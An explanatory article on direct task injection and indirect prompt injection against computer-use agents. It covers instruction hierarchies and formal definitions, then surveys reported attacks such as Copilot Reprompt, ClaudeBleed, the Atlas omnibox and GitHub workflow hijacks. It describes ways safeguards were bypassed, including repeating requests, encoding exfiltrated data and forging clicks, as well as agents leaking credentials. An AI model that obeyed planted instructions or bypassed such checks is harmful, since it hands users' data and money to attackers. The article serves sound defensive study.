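# Direct task injection against computer-use agents, and how it differs from indirect prompt injection

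## How a computer-use agent carries out a task

A computer-use agent is a language model and supporting software that together operate a computer for someone. It looks at screenshots, clicks, types, scrolls and runs commands until it has finished a job such as ordering a product or filling out a form. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for agents that work across a whole desktop, stay inside a web browser or control other devices. A tool-using agent is similar, but it acts by calling defined functions, such as one that sends an email, and may never see a screen.

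A computer-use agent can read a stranger's email and spend its user's money within a few minutes, which makes it worth attacking. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in something the agent will read while it works, such as a web page or a file. In direct task injection, the attacker puts the instruction where the agent gets its tasks. Both attacks depend on how the agent normally works.

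### The agent loop

The model controls the computer through a program that the developer writes. Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, describes the exchange. The program sends the model a task and a list of the actions it may request, 17 of them in the current version. The model replies with a request, such as a left click at given pixel coordinates. The program performs the click on a virtual machine or in another isolated environment, then returns the result, often with a new screenshot. The model reads the result and requests the next action. This "agent loop" runs until the model replies without requesting an action or the loop reaches a turn limit. OpenAI's developer guide describes the same cycle of sending a task, executing actions and returning a screenshot.

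An agent can take several actions between one look at the screen and the next. Anthropic's model can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and the program runs them in order and stops at the first failure. OpenAI recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write a short script, so that a single call can contain loops and conditions.

Suppose an office manager asks a desktop agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The names and sums are made up, but the steps follow the two companies' guides.

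1. The manager types a request to pay the invoice that Marlow Print emailed this morning. The program sends the model this request, along with its standing instructions and the descriptions of its tools.
2. The model asks for a screenshot. The program captures the screen, which shows a desktop with a mail program open, and returns the image.
3. The model requests a click on the message from Marlow Print and another screenshot. The new image shows an invoice for £1,240, with a due date and the number of the account to pay.
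4. The model opens the company's bank in the browser, where the manager has already logged in. It types the payee, account number, amount and reference into the payment form, then asks for a zoomed image of the form to check the digits.
5. Before the click on "Pay", the program pauses and shows the payment to the manager, who approves it. The program performs the click.
6. The next screenshot shows the bank's confirmation. The model requests no further action and replies that it has paid the invoice. The loop ends.

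The developer has to decide whether to include the pause in step 5. OpenAI advises developers to keep users in control of purchases and other actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic adds that the program should make such a check before each action in a batch, since one batch can complete a multistep operation.

Nothing went wrong in this run, but text written by a stranger determined where the money went. The manager never typed the account number, so the agent had to take it from the email. If the agent had been required to ignore the contents of emails, it could not have completed the task.

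### What the model reads, and who writes it

On every turn, the model works from its context, which is the full record of the task so far, ending with the latest screenshot. In Anthropic's sample code, the program appends each reply and each result to a list and sends the entire list again. In the invoice run, the context fills up as follows.

| Part of the context | When it enters | Who can normally write to it |
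|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Step 1 | The company that provides the model, and the developer |
| Tool descriptions | Step 1 | The provider or the developer; for a tool that runs elsewhere, its operator |
| User task | Step 1 | The office manager |
| Memory, if the agent keeps one | Step 1 | The agent, from earlier tasks; sometimes the user |
| The model's own replies and requests | Step 2 onward | The model |
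| Observations (screenshots, page text, files, tool results) | Step 2 onward | Anyone whose words can reach the screen: the supplier, the bank, the sender of any other email in view |

Some of these rows mix text from different sources or of different kinds. When a developer switches on computer use, Anthropic's system generates its own system prompt text and combines it with the developer's. Tool descriptions can also contain instructions. The one in OpenAI's sample code includes an instruction to inspect the screen before acting. Memory is the most mixed. Chen and colleagues count stored plans, past interactions and retrieved documents as part of it, so a remembered note may contain text from somebody's web page.

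The task channel is any input that the agent treats as stating its task, chiefly the user's message, such as the manager's request. The observation channel is what the agent reads while working, such as the inbox, the invoice and the bank's page. The parts of a system prompt that set the agent's job also belong to the task channel. A line in memory or a tool description can belong to either channel, depending on whether the agent treats it as an order.

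The definition depends on how the agent treats a text because the software's labels don't match the two channels. Each message in the context has a role, such as "system", "user" or "tool". But in Anthropic's interface the program returns screenshots inside a message with the role "user", the same role as the manager's request, and only a marker on the inner block identifies the content as a tool result. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, describes the user role as "input from end users, or a catch-all for data". A role label therefore doesn't record a text's provenance, meaning where it came from and who could have written it. In the invoice run, the only sign of who wrote the email is the sender's name in the screenshot.

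### Why an observation can act as an order

The model receives all of these parts as one sequence. OpenAI explains that software first converts each message into tokens, small units such as a word or a piece of a word. Role labels mark the source of each part of the sequence, but commands and the material to work on still arrive in the same sequence.

In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the vulnerability to OpenAI under the name "command injection". A Twitter user used the term "prompt injection" the same month, and the programmer Simon Willison popularized it in September. In early demonstrations, an application asked a model to translate whatever a visitor typed, the visitor typed a command instead, and the model obeyed it. The visitor was the attacker, and the application's developer was the target. In 2023, *Not what you've signed up for*, by Kai Greshake and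 colleagues, described the indirect form, in which the command is in outside material that the model retrieves for an innocent user.

The name refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a surname. Programmers can largely prevent it by passing the command and the data to the database separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be prevented as thoroughly, because a language model does not distinguish data from instructions.

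Model developers instead use the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that the model should apply when instructions conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, credit the idea to Wallace and colleagues (2024), who put the system message first, the user's message second and tool content last. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. OpenAI has since added a developer level between system and user. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, including one for each user's saved configuration just above the user's message. OpenAI deliberately ranks many of its own rules below the user's message so that users can override them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it gives the example of a user who asks for a roast,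 which the model should generally provide despite a lower-ranked policy against abuse.

Guo and colleagues also state the rule formally. Write $\mathcal{C}_i$ for the responses that the *i*-th role accepts, counting down from the highest, and $\mathcal{B}_i$ for those still open once that role has had its turn. At the start, $\mathcal{B}_0$ contains every response the model could give. Then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if that intersection is not empty,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

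Each role narrows the options left open by the roles above it, and the agent disregards any instruction that would leave no options. If the developer's prompt forbids payments above £5,000, the agent can follow the manager's request to pay £1,240 but not a request to pay £8,000.

Taken literally, this rule lets an agent follow an instruction in an email as long as it doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked instruction. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, for example, an email could also get the agent to forward the invoice to another address, because the two requests don't contradict each other. Guo and colleagues presumably don't intend this, since they describe tool messages as untrusted. OpenAI's rulebook is stricter and gives tool outputs, quoted text and images no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates some to them.

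The manager did delegate in the invoice run, though, by allowing the email to supply an amount and an account number, and presumably nothing more. The model has to work out from context where that permission stops. Under the definitions in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), no message is inherently an instruction or data, and each has an instruction component and a data component that depend on the situation. Its example is a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, followed by a user's message and an email. The email is only something to read in one version of the scenario, but in the other the same text implies a directive to share the details, which conflicts with the system prompt. A filter that examined only the email could not tell the two cases apart.

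The hierarchy also ranks text by the slot it occupies, whoever wrote it. Whatever arrives as the user's message gets the user's rank.

Models learn this ranking through dedicated training, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes, and can still give too much internal weight to a lower-ranked request. An operating system blocks an ordinary program from overwriting a protected file, but no comparable mechanism stops a low-ranked instruction from determining the model's next action. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers fix the role labels during training, so models learn fewer than five ranks, and it is unclear whether they can handle more.

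Models learn the ranking unevenly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) set system instructions against user instructions in eight models. Some followed the system prompt, some favoured the user, and in others it made no difference which channel held the instruction. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, usually followed the user, yet its internal activations already encoded which instruction it would follow. Pushing those activations in a suitable direction raised its compliance with the system prompt from 0.132 to 0.530. So a model can represent a conflict internally and still resolve it the wrong way, although this part of the evidence covers only one model and four conflicts. The conflicts also involved only formatting, wording and style, which a program can check automatically, and the same pattern may not hold where money or safety is at stake.

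Training helps models follow higher-ranked instructions over lower-ranked ones. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, against a second model that kept searching for instructions that would make it violate this ranking. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks, roughly the share of cases in which the model kept to the higher-ranked instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed about 12% of the time. One of the attacks held back for testing placed a fake system message inside lower-ranked text to make that text appear higher-ranked. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes obeys commands it finds on a web page or in an image, even when they conflict with the developers' instructions.

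### Attack success rate and utility

Researchers who test agents distinguish the user task, which is what the legitimate user asked for, from the attacker task, which is what the attacker wants done instead or as well. The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the agent carries out the attacker task. If an attacker wants the £1,240 sent to a different account, and the agent sends it there in 12 of 100 runs, the rate is 12%. Researchers differ on what counts as carrying out the task. Some might count a run as soon as the agent types the wrong account number, while others might count it only when the payment goes through. The second group would report a lower rate for the same behaviour.

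Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes. It must be reported with the attack success rate because an agent can be safe but useless. An agent that refuses to open email will never obey an instruction in an email, but it will also never pay Marlow Print. Guo and colleagues faced this problem in training, where a model can learn to refuse anything that mentions a password. They therefore included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. On tests of that kind, the trained model's score rose from 0.79 to 1.00. On a similar test from outside their dataset, it fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and in ordinary conversation its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

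## What direct task injection is, and other uses of the words

Direct task injection is an attack in which the attacker's instruction reaches the agent through the task channel, where the agent takes its orders. This is a working definition, because the phrase doesn't seem to have a standard one. Searches for the phrase return papers on "direct prompt injection", the nearest established term, and papers that use "task injection" for a different attack.

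"Direct prompt injection" would be a poor substitute for "direct task injection" because researchers disagree about who the attacker is. Many use the term for attacks by the agent's own user, such as an office manager who orders the agent to break company rules. But a stranger who slips a line into the manager's request also works through the task channel, and in that case the manager is the victim.

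### The two attacks in symbols

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, describe both routes with one notation. They write what a tool-using agent does at turn $t$ as

$$T_t = \mathcal{A}(I_{\mathrm{sys}}, I_u, H_{t-1}, C_t).$$

The agent $\mathcal{A}$ takes as input the system instruction $I_{\mathrm{sys}}$, the user's query $I_u$, the history $H_{t-1}$ of earlier tool calls and observations, and the context $C_t$, which is material retrieved from outside, such as a web page or an email. It outputs $T_t$, which is a tool call (a function name and its arguments), or nothing if the agent calls no tool.

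A direct attack changes the query:

$$I_u^{\mathrm{adv}} = I_u \oplus \delta_{\mathrm{dir}}.$$

An indirect attack leaves the query alone and changes the context:

$$C_t^{\mathrm{adv}} = C_t \oplus \delta_{\mathrm{ind}}.$$

In each line, $\delta$ is the payload (the attacker's text), and $\oplus$ means adding it to an otherwise harmless input. On either route, the attacker cannot alter the agent, the system instruction or the tools.

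In the invoice run, $I_u$ is the manager's request to pay the invoice from Marlow Print. In a direct attack, the payload would be an extra sentence in that request naming a different account for the money. The agent would have it from step 1, before opening any email. The supplier's genuine email would still show the right account number, but the wrong one would be in the user's message, which outranks an email in the instruction hierarchy. An agent that applied the hierarchy correctly would therefore be inclined to pay the attacker.

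In an indirect attack, the manager's request stays as typed, and the attacker puts the extra sentence in the email. The agent reads that sentence only at step 3, when it opens the message. The hierarchy helps the defender here because the agent can compare the sentence with the manager's unaltered request.

A computer-use agent takes screenshots whether an attack is direct or indirect, so $C_t$ should not be empty for a direct attack. Ying and colleagues set $C_t = \emptyset$ because they assume that a direct attack involves no outside context, which suits a chatbot that answers a single message. In the invoice run, a direct attack would combine an altered $I_u$ with a genuine $C_t$.

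The $\oplus$ sign also suggests that the attacker always adds something, but a fraudster could send an invoice with a false account number and no instruction to the agent. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) treats a case like this as indirect prompt injection. It calls attacks "value substitution" when the task requires a value and the attacker's text replaces it. The attacker in that work never controls the user's instruction, so the paper's results apply only to indirect prompt injection.

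### Other attacks with similar names

In late 2025, Google's Bug Hunters blog published a post titled "Task Injection – Exploiting agency of autonomous AI agents". "Task injection" probably refers to an attack that *Operating Operator* (Kokatsu, 2025) presented in July 2025 as "Prompt Inception", although the slides don't use Google's term. The attacker gives the agent a small chore that seems to be part of its main task, and completing the chore leaks data or causes some other harm.

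Kokatsu notes that browsing is full of such chores. Someone who only wants to read the news may first have to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from bots), answer a cookie notice and close a subscription offer. He built a page that looked like a CAPTCHA and targeted Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. The "puzzle" was a small Google sign-in panel, cropped so that only the user's email address was visible. A browser normally stops one site's code from reading another site's panel, but Operator could see everything on the screen, and it solved the supposed puzzle. The page needed no command to abandon the user's task, because solving a CAPTCHA looked like part of it.

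Under the working definition, this attack is indirect because the planted task comes from a web page. "Task" in the attack's name refers only to what the attacker plants, while in "direct task injection" it also refers to the channel the attacker uses.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, also uses "task injection" for an indirect attack. The attacker spreads the instructions over several observations and uses plausible intermediate steps to link the harmful action to the user's task. For instance, if the user asks for a calendar entry and the attacker wants an email sent, a search of the inbox can connect the two. Kokatsu's attack also makes the attacker's task look relevant, but it needed only a single page to get the email address out of Operator. *Mind the Web* (2025) uses a similar term, "task-aligned injection", for an attack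 through web content that the agent encounters while browsing.

The word "direct" can also describe how an attack is worded. Ying and colleagues test seven wordings and call the plainest one "Direct". It states the attacker task without disguise, whereas another wording tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. They use all seven on both routes, so their results include a "Direct" attack under indirect injection, which is a plainly worded instruction inside a tool result.

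A reader who thought that label referred to the route would badly misread the results. With no defence, the "Direct" wording succeeded in 97.00% of cases when it was part of the user's query and in 2.78% when it was in retrieved content. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of the route, but the 2.78% is not a success rate for direct injection. Jiang and colleagues use "direct injection" in the same sense, for an attacker task stated outright in an observation, and remark that agents typically detect and reject it.

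*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) divides attacks differently, by whether the injecting party can reach the agent on demand. In this paper, that party is a tracer who feeds an agent marked text to find its owner. Injection is "direct" if the agent accepts contact, for example through a chatbot or a phone line. It is "indirect" if the tracer has to leave the text in advance somewhere the agent is likely to go. This requires predicting the agent's path, which is easy if the agent keeps returning to one place and harder if it only follows a general pattern.

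The two meanings of "direct" often coincide. A message to a support chatbot is direct in both senses, because the tracer can send it at will and the chatbot treats it as a request. An injection can also be direct in only one sense. *Who Owns This Agent?* counts an agent that regularly checks an interface for new data as reachable on demand, but such an agent may treat what it finds there as material to read, which would make the injection indirect under the working definition.

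### Who the attacker is

Any of three people could be behind a direct attack. The table shows what each might do in the invoice run, assuming the company's standing instructions forbid payments above £5,000.

| Attacker | What happens | Who is harmed | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who overrides the developer | The manager tells the agent to disregard the limit and pay £8,000 | The company | Keep to the limit |
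| A user who asks for harm | The manager asks the agent to forge an invoice and send it to a customer | The customer | Refuse |
| An outsider who alters the request | Someone adds a sentence to the manager's request, naming a different account | The manager and the company | Pay Marlow Print and disregard the addition, or ask the manager |

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, have in mind a user who tries to override the developer's instructions. In their example, a company tells its customer-service agent never to reveal how it calculates prices, and a logged-in customer tells the agent to ignore this and explain the calculation. The request is a problem because it conflicts with the developer's instructions. It isn't harmful in itself, and an internal auditor might properly make it.

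Other researchers treat the attacker as a user who asks for harm. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents in working software environments, sends unsafe requests through the same channel as ordinary ones. Some ask for the harmful thing outright, while others invent a pretext, obscure the wording or mix a harmful job with a harmless one. The framework tests whether the agent considers safety even when the request comes from its user. The agent can pass by refusing, explaining why the request is unsafe, or seeking further authorization before an irreversible step. The more exact word for a harmful request from the agent's own authorized user is misuse.

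*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) groups direct prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to act against its safety training, because in both "the user input itself is adversarial". Siu and colleagues distinguish the two. They say a jailbreak asks for something the agent should refuse anyone, such as help with a biological weapon, while direct injection asks for something this user is not allowed to have in this setting. They conclude that an agent can resist jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to direct injection.

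None of these definitions clearly includes the outsider. *Mind the Web* comes closest to giving a reason, objecting that direct injection assumes the attacker has access to the agent itself, "which is unrealistic in most scenarios". The objection is fair if the attacker has to sit at the manager's keyboard or log in to the manager's account. It is weaker if the manager can paste the attacker's sentence into the request without noticing it, because the outsider then needs no access.

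A direct attack is more serious when it comes from an outsider who reaches the task channel than when it comes from a user, because the outsider can compromise agents that serve other people. Jiang and colleagues consider hostile users a narrower threat than indirect injection because a hostile user can attack only their own copy of an agent, while a planted instruction can compromise other people's agents.

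Ying and colleagues say that the direct attacker "acts as the user", but their experiment better fits an outside attacker. They paired each of seven language-processing tasks, as the user's task, with each of the same seven as the attacker's task. With 100 examples per pair, this gave 4,900 cases. They measured both the attack success rate and utility. Utility would hardly matter if the user were the attacker, because the user would presumably not care about the original task.

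The distinction also affects what counts as a good defence. An agent is right to reject the whole message if a manager asks for a forged invoice. But if an outsider has altered the message, rejecting all of it leaves Marlow Print unpaid, and anyone able to add a sentence could stop the agent from working.

### Testing a formal definition on the outsider

Siu and colleagues also express their definitions as formulas, so one can check whether they cover the outsider. The formulas rely on "oracles", ideal functions that supply information a real system could only estimate:

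- $H_p$ extracts the objective $o_0$ from the user's prompt $p$.
- $H_{Tr}$ gives 1 if the agent's actions and observations so far, written $\mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}$, serve a given objective, and 0 if they don't.
- $H_a$ does the same for a single action $a_t$.
- $I$ identifies the inputs that acted as instructions for that action.
- $\mathcal{L}$ traces each input to its sources.

Direct prompt injection occurs when

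$$H_{Tr}(\mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}, o_{\mathrm{system}}) = 0,$$

where $o_{\mathrm{system}}$ is the objective set by the developer's instructions. In words, the agent's conduct no longer serves that objective, and the reason is that an authenticated user told it to put the user's commands first.

Indirect prompt injection has two conditions. At least one source $s$ of an instruction that the agent followed must lie outside $\mathbf{S}_{\mathrm{auth},t}$, the set of users and system processes authenticated at that moment, and the action must fail to serve the user's objective:

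$$s \notin \mathbf{S}_{\mathrm{auth},t} \quad \text{and} \quad H_a(a_t, \mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 0.$$

The condition on the action keeps the definition from covering ordinary delegation, such as the manager's reliance on the emailed invoice. If a user asks a cooking agent to follow a recipe from a website, the agent gets the oven temperature from a stranger, but using it serves the user's request.

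Now suppose an outsider adds a sentence to the manager's request, directing the £1,240 to another account. The amount is below the limit, and the company's standing instructions don't restrict who can receive money. The payment doesn't conflict with $o_{\mathrm{system}}$, so the definition of direct injection doesn't apply. If the outsider had asked for £8,000, the formula would apply but its explanation would not, because the manager never asked the agent to put anyone's commands above the company's.

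The definition of indirect injection doesn't apply either. Siu and colleagues trace a user's prompt to the authenticated user, which would make the manager the source of the added sentence. Even if a perfect $\mathcal{L}$ traced this sentence to the outsider, satisfying the condition on the source, $H_p$ would still extract the objective from the entire prompt, including the addition. Paying the outsider's account would then be part of $o_0$, so the action would serve the objective and $H_a$ would equal 1.

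Their general test for a secure action has the same weakness. It lets an unauthenticated source direct the agent as long as the action serves $o_0$, which is how it allows for the recipe. The manager is allowed to make payments, so the attack also doesn't fit their "confused deputy" category, in which an agent uses its own permissions to do something that its user isn't allowed to do.

The remaining check, data isolation, requires every source of a tool call's arguments to have permission to send data to the destination. With a perfect $\mathcal{L}$, the false account number would count as the outsider's data, and the outsider presumably has no permission to send anything to the company's bank. The framework could therefore flag the payment as insecure, but it would classify it as a forbidden flow of information, not as either kind of prompt injection.

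The attack would fit one of the two definitions if $H_p$ were changed slightly, to extract the objective only from the words that the manager wrote. Paying the outsider would then no longer serve the user's objective, and the instruction would come from an unauthenticated source. Under the formula, those two conditions make the attack *indirect* prompt injection, even though the text arrived in the user's message. Siu and colleagues probably didn't intend this, as they describe indirect injection in terms of web pages, documents and emails. Their formula depends on who wrote the instruction, whereas the working definition of direct task injection depends on the channel that carried it.

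The change would also be hard to implement. A defence would have to separate the manager's own words from the rest of the message, but the "user" label covers the whole message.

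## How an attacker's text gets into the task channel

An attacker can put text into the task channel without using the user's keyboard. Besides what the user types, the software may take text from the clipboard, a link, another program or a comment on a public website, and the agent may treat any of it as a request from its user.

### A hostile person with legitimate access

In the simplest route, the attacker controls the input field and types the malicious instruction, which requires no flaw in the software. *CoSnitch* (2026), a report on Microsoft's Copilot assistant by the data-security company Varonis, defines direct prompt injection this way.

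Suppose the office manager goes to lunch without locking the computer, and a colleague asks the agent to pay £1,240 into the colleague's own account. The colleague controls the entire request and puts it in the task channel by typing it. The agent treats the request as the manager's because it arrives in the manager's session.

An agent shared by a whole office has the same problem even if everyone locks their screens. If the agent is logged in to the company's bank, a temp who is only allowed to look up invoices can also tell it to make a payment. The agent can tell that the request came from someone with access, but it may have no record of what that person is allowed to do. This case borders on misuse because the temp is an authorized user of the agent, but the authority to make payments belongs to the manager.

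No patch can close this route completely, because the task channel is working as intended. The company can give each person their own login and permissions, which limits what a hostile employee can make the agent do.

### Text that a victim pastes or runs

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, uses one bar for both web addresses and commands to its agent. Jordà (2025), in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker embeds an instruction in a string that looks like a web address but contains a deliberate error. When the victim pastes the string into the bar, Atlas treats all of it as a prompt because the address isn't valid. The agent treats the instruction as the user's own, and Jordà warns that it may apply fewer safety checks than it would to text from a web page.

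A "Copy link" button on a web page could put the string on the victim's clipboard, and few people read a long address before pasting it. In Jordà's demonstration, the agent opened the website of NeuralTrust, the security company that published his findings. He suggests a similar string could make the agent delete files from the user's Google Drive, but he doesn't report testing that.

Futurism distinguishes this attack from indirect injection because the victim has to copy and paste the text. NeuralTrust found and published the flaw on 24 October 2025, and Jordà mentions no fix in the post.

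An attacker's text can get in the same way through ready-made prompts. If the manager copies a long template for processing invoices from a website, a line near the end could name an account for the payment. The agent would receive that line as part of the manager's request.

Some agents also load "skills", which are downloadable packages of instructions that sometimes include code. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* mentions an audit of nearly 4,000 skills on the ClawHub marketplace, which found at least one security flaw in more than a third of them. Not every flaw is a planted instruction, so the figure is only a loose guide to how often attackers can use this route.

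### Links that fill in the prompt

Many AI sites read text from a parameter in the web address, often called "q", and copy it into the prompt box. This lets people start a conversation from a link.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack that used this feature in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The attacker sends the victim a link to Microsoft's own site with a prompt written into it. When the victim clicks the link, the site runs the prompt "exactly as if the user had manually entered it". Copilot then works in the victim's logged-in session and can use the victim's data.

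This kind of attack leaves the agent with no honest request to compare with the attacker's. In the notation of Ying and colleagues, a direct attacker adds a payload to the user's query. Here the attacker supplies the whole query:

$$I_u^{\mathrm{adv}} = \delta_{\mathrm{dir}}.$$

If the agent checked each action against the user's request, it would conclude that the user wanted the data sent to the attacker.

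Reprompt also used a direct instruction to give authority to later, indirect ones. The first prompt told Copilot to fetch a page from the attacker's server and follow the instructions on it. Each page contained a request for another piece of information, such as the user's location or a summary of the last conversation, and the next address to visit. These later instructions arrived through the observation channel, where they would normally have no authority, but the first prompt appeared to come from the user and delegated authority to them. Someone who inspected only the original link couldn't tell what the attacker would eventually steal.

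Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from web requests. Varonis found that it covered only the first attempt, so its researchers told Copilot to do everything twice.

In CoSnitch, the "q" parameter alone only filled in the prompt box, presumably after a change by Microsoft, so the victim would still have had to press Enter. An undocumented second parameter made the prompt run as soon as the page loaded. The researchers learned about it by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically. One answer named the parameter and described the protections that had supposedly disabled it, but the parameter still worked.

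Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, but Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described a similar attack on that product's enterprise search. The attacker's prompt arrived in a parameter meant for a search query, and the researchers combined it with two conventional web bugs to steal data. The Next Web notes that the victim clicked only once and never typed a prompt.

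Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, also read parts of a link as instructions to its agent. LayerX, a browser-security company, found that one parameter in the link made the agent consult its memory of the user instead of searching the web. Perplexity's checks against sending out sensitive data failed when the attacker's prompt told the agent to encode the data first.

In August 2026, researchers attacked Atlassian's workplace assistant, Rovo, with both direct and indirect injection. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) showed that one click on a link could place an attacker's instructions in the user's session as trusted input. PromptArmor, another security company, instead hid instructions in an uploaded file, according to The Hacker News (2026). Either attack could send a company's internal data to an outsider.

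Atlassian has fixed the link flaw, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports. PromptArmor's account is the only source for the file attack, and The Hacker News could not confirm a fix for it. Fixing how Rovo handles links would not protect it against a hostile file.

The vendors responded to the link attacks as follows.

| Product and attack | What the attacker could obtain | Vendor's response |
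|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet (LayerX) | Email and calendar data | Received the report on 27 August 2025, found no security impact and marked it "Not Applicable" |
| Copilot Personal, Reprompt (Varonis) | Personal details and past conversations | Confirmed a patch in January 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, SearchLeak (The Next Web) | Email, meeting details, company files and login codes | Mitigated the flaw on Microsoft's own servers |
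| Rovo, RovoBlast (Infosecurity Magazine) | Company data available to the user | Fixed |
| Copilot Personal, CoSnitch (Varonis) | Email (including a password, in one test), files and calendar | Received the report in December 2025 and shipped patches on 18 August 2026 |

All five demonstrations came from companies that sell security products, and Varonis found no evidence that anyone had used CoSnitch in a real attack. The fixes by Microsoft and Atlassian are good evidence that the flaws in their products existed. For Comet, the only evidence is LayerX's claim, which Perplexity disputes.

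### Endpoints that accept orders without checking the sender

Some agents accept tasks from other programs. Suppose an office manager sends tasks to an agent by chat message, through a gateway that forwards every message without checking the sender. A stranger who learned the agent's number could then order a payment. The stranger would control the whole message, the gateway would put it in the task channel, and the agent would treat it as the manager's.

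Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model work in the user's browser, had a comparable flaw. It accepted commands from scripts running on claude.ai, Anthropic's own site. LayerX found that the extension checked which site a command came from, but not which program was running the script. Other extensions can insert scripts into a page, so a malicious one could send commands that appeared to come from Anthropic's site.

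LayerX's test extension needed no special permissions. It could run any prompt, bypass requests for user confirmation, and act on sites such as Gmail and GitHub. The flaw became known as ClaudeBleed.

Anthropic's update added internal checks but left external access open, according to Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data*. In May 2026, Anthropic limited outside callers to a fixed set of tasks (The Hacker News, 2026). Manifold Security found that a rogue extension could still start those tasks without the user. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the patch changed which requests were possible without restricting who could make them.

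According to Constantin (2026) in *AI agent security*, the remaining flaw is that the extension waits for the user to click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but never checks whether the click is real. Six lines of code can forge the click. The tasks can read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold reported the problem on 21 May and, according to TechRadar, still found it in the version released on 7 July.

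Constantin writes that any installed extension could do this. The Hacker News reports that the extension must be able to run a script on claude.ai, which is more plausible because the forged click has to happen on that site.

In this version of the attack, the attacker only chooses one of nine tasks that Anthropic wrote. None of the attacker's own words reach the agent, so a filter that looked for malicious text would find nothing wrong. The attack still fits the working definition of direct task injection because the attacker decides what the agent is asked to do. In the default mode, the user has to approve the task in a dialog box, but with "Act without asking" switched on, the agent reads the data without showing the user anything.

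### Workflows that copy public text into a prompt

GitHub is a site where developers store and discuss code. On many public projects, anyone with an account can open an issue, which reports a problem, or a pull request, which proposes a change. The project can set up a workflow, an automated series of steps, that runs whenever someone opens one. If a step copies text from the issue or pull request into an agent's prompt, a stranger can write part of the agent's task.

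The security researcher Aonan Guan hijacked three agents that work with GitHub text, as The Next Web reports:

- **Claude Code Security Review:** This Anthropic tool checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. Guan put an instruction in the title of a pull request, and the agent's reply, which the workflow posted as a public comment, contained secret credentials.
- **Gemini CLI Action:** Guan added a section to an issue that falsely presented itself as trusted content. Google's agent then published its own API key, the secret code that gives access to the model.
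- **Copilot Agent:** Guan hid an instruction in an issue so that it didn't appear on the web page. When a developer assigned the issue to GitHub's agent, the agent followed the hidden text.

The Next Web calls all of these attacks indirect. Under the working definition, whether an attack is direct or indirect depends on how the agent receives the text. A pull request's title belongs to the observation channel if the agent fetches it with a tool while reviewing the code, but it may belong to the task channel if the workflow pastes it into the prompt alongside the developer's instructions. The Copilot attack looks direct because a developer who assigns an issue to an agent is asking it to do what the issue describes, even though the developer in this case couldn't see all of the description.

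The three companies paid Guan bounties, including $100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub, but published no security advisories, though Anthropic updated the security section of its documentation. The Next Web refers to users on "vulnerable versions", which suggests that newer versions are safer, but it describes no specific fix. Users of the older versions may never learn of the problem.

### One agent giving orders to another

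One agent's output can also become another agent's task. Lisichkin found a case of this in the public repository for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) (*I'll Just Call You*, 2026). His employer, Pillar Security, reported it to Google in June 2026 and published the details on 3 August.

The repository had a triage agent that could read, label and comment on pull requests from the public. A second agent, based on Gemini, had more power and followed instructions in comments that began by mentioning it. The workflow that started it accepted these comments only from privileged accounts, such as those of project members and collaborators.

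The ADK team had set up the triage agent with an ordinary user account called adk-bot, and this account had the rank of collaborator. A comment by the triage agent could therefore start the second agent. An attack would go like this:

1. The attacker opens a pull request. Its description contains an ordinary-looking code change and a note about how to triage it.
2. The new pull request starts the triage workflow, and the triage agent reads the description. The attacker's text is now in that agent's observation channel.
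3. The note claims that the project's normal procedure is to hand this kind of change to the automated reviewer. The triage agent posts the comment that the note asks for, which mentions the second agent and continues with the attacker's order.
4. Another workflow detects the comment and checks which account posted it. The account is adk-bot, a collaborator, so the comment passes.
5. The workflow gives the comment to the second agent as its prompt. The attacker's text is now in the task channel.
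6. The second agent carries out the order as if a maintainer had given it.

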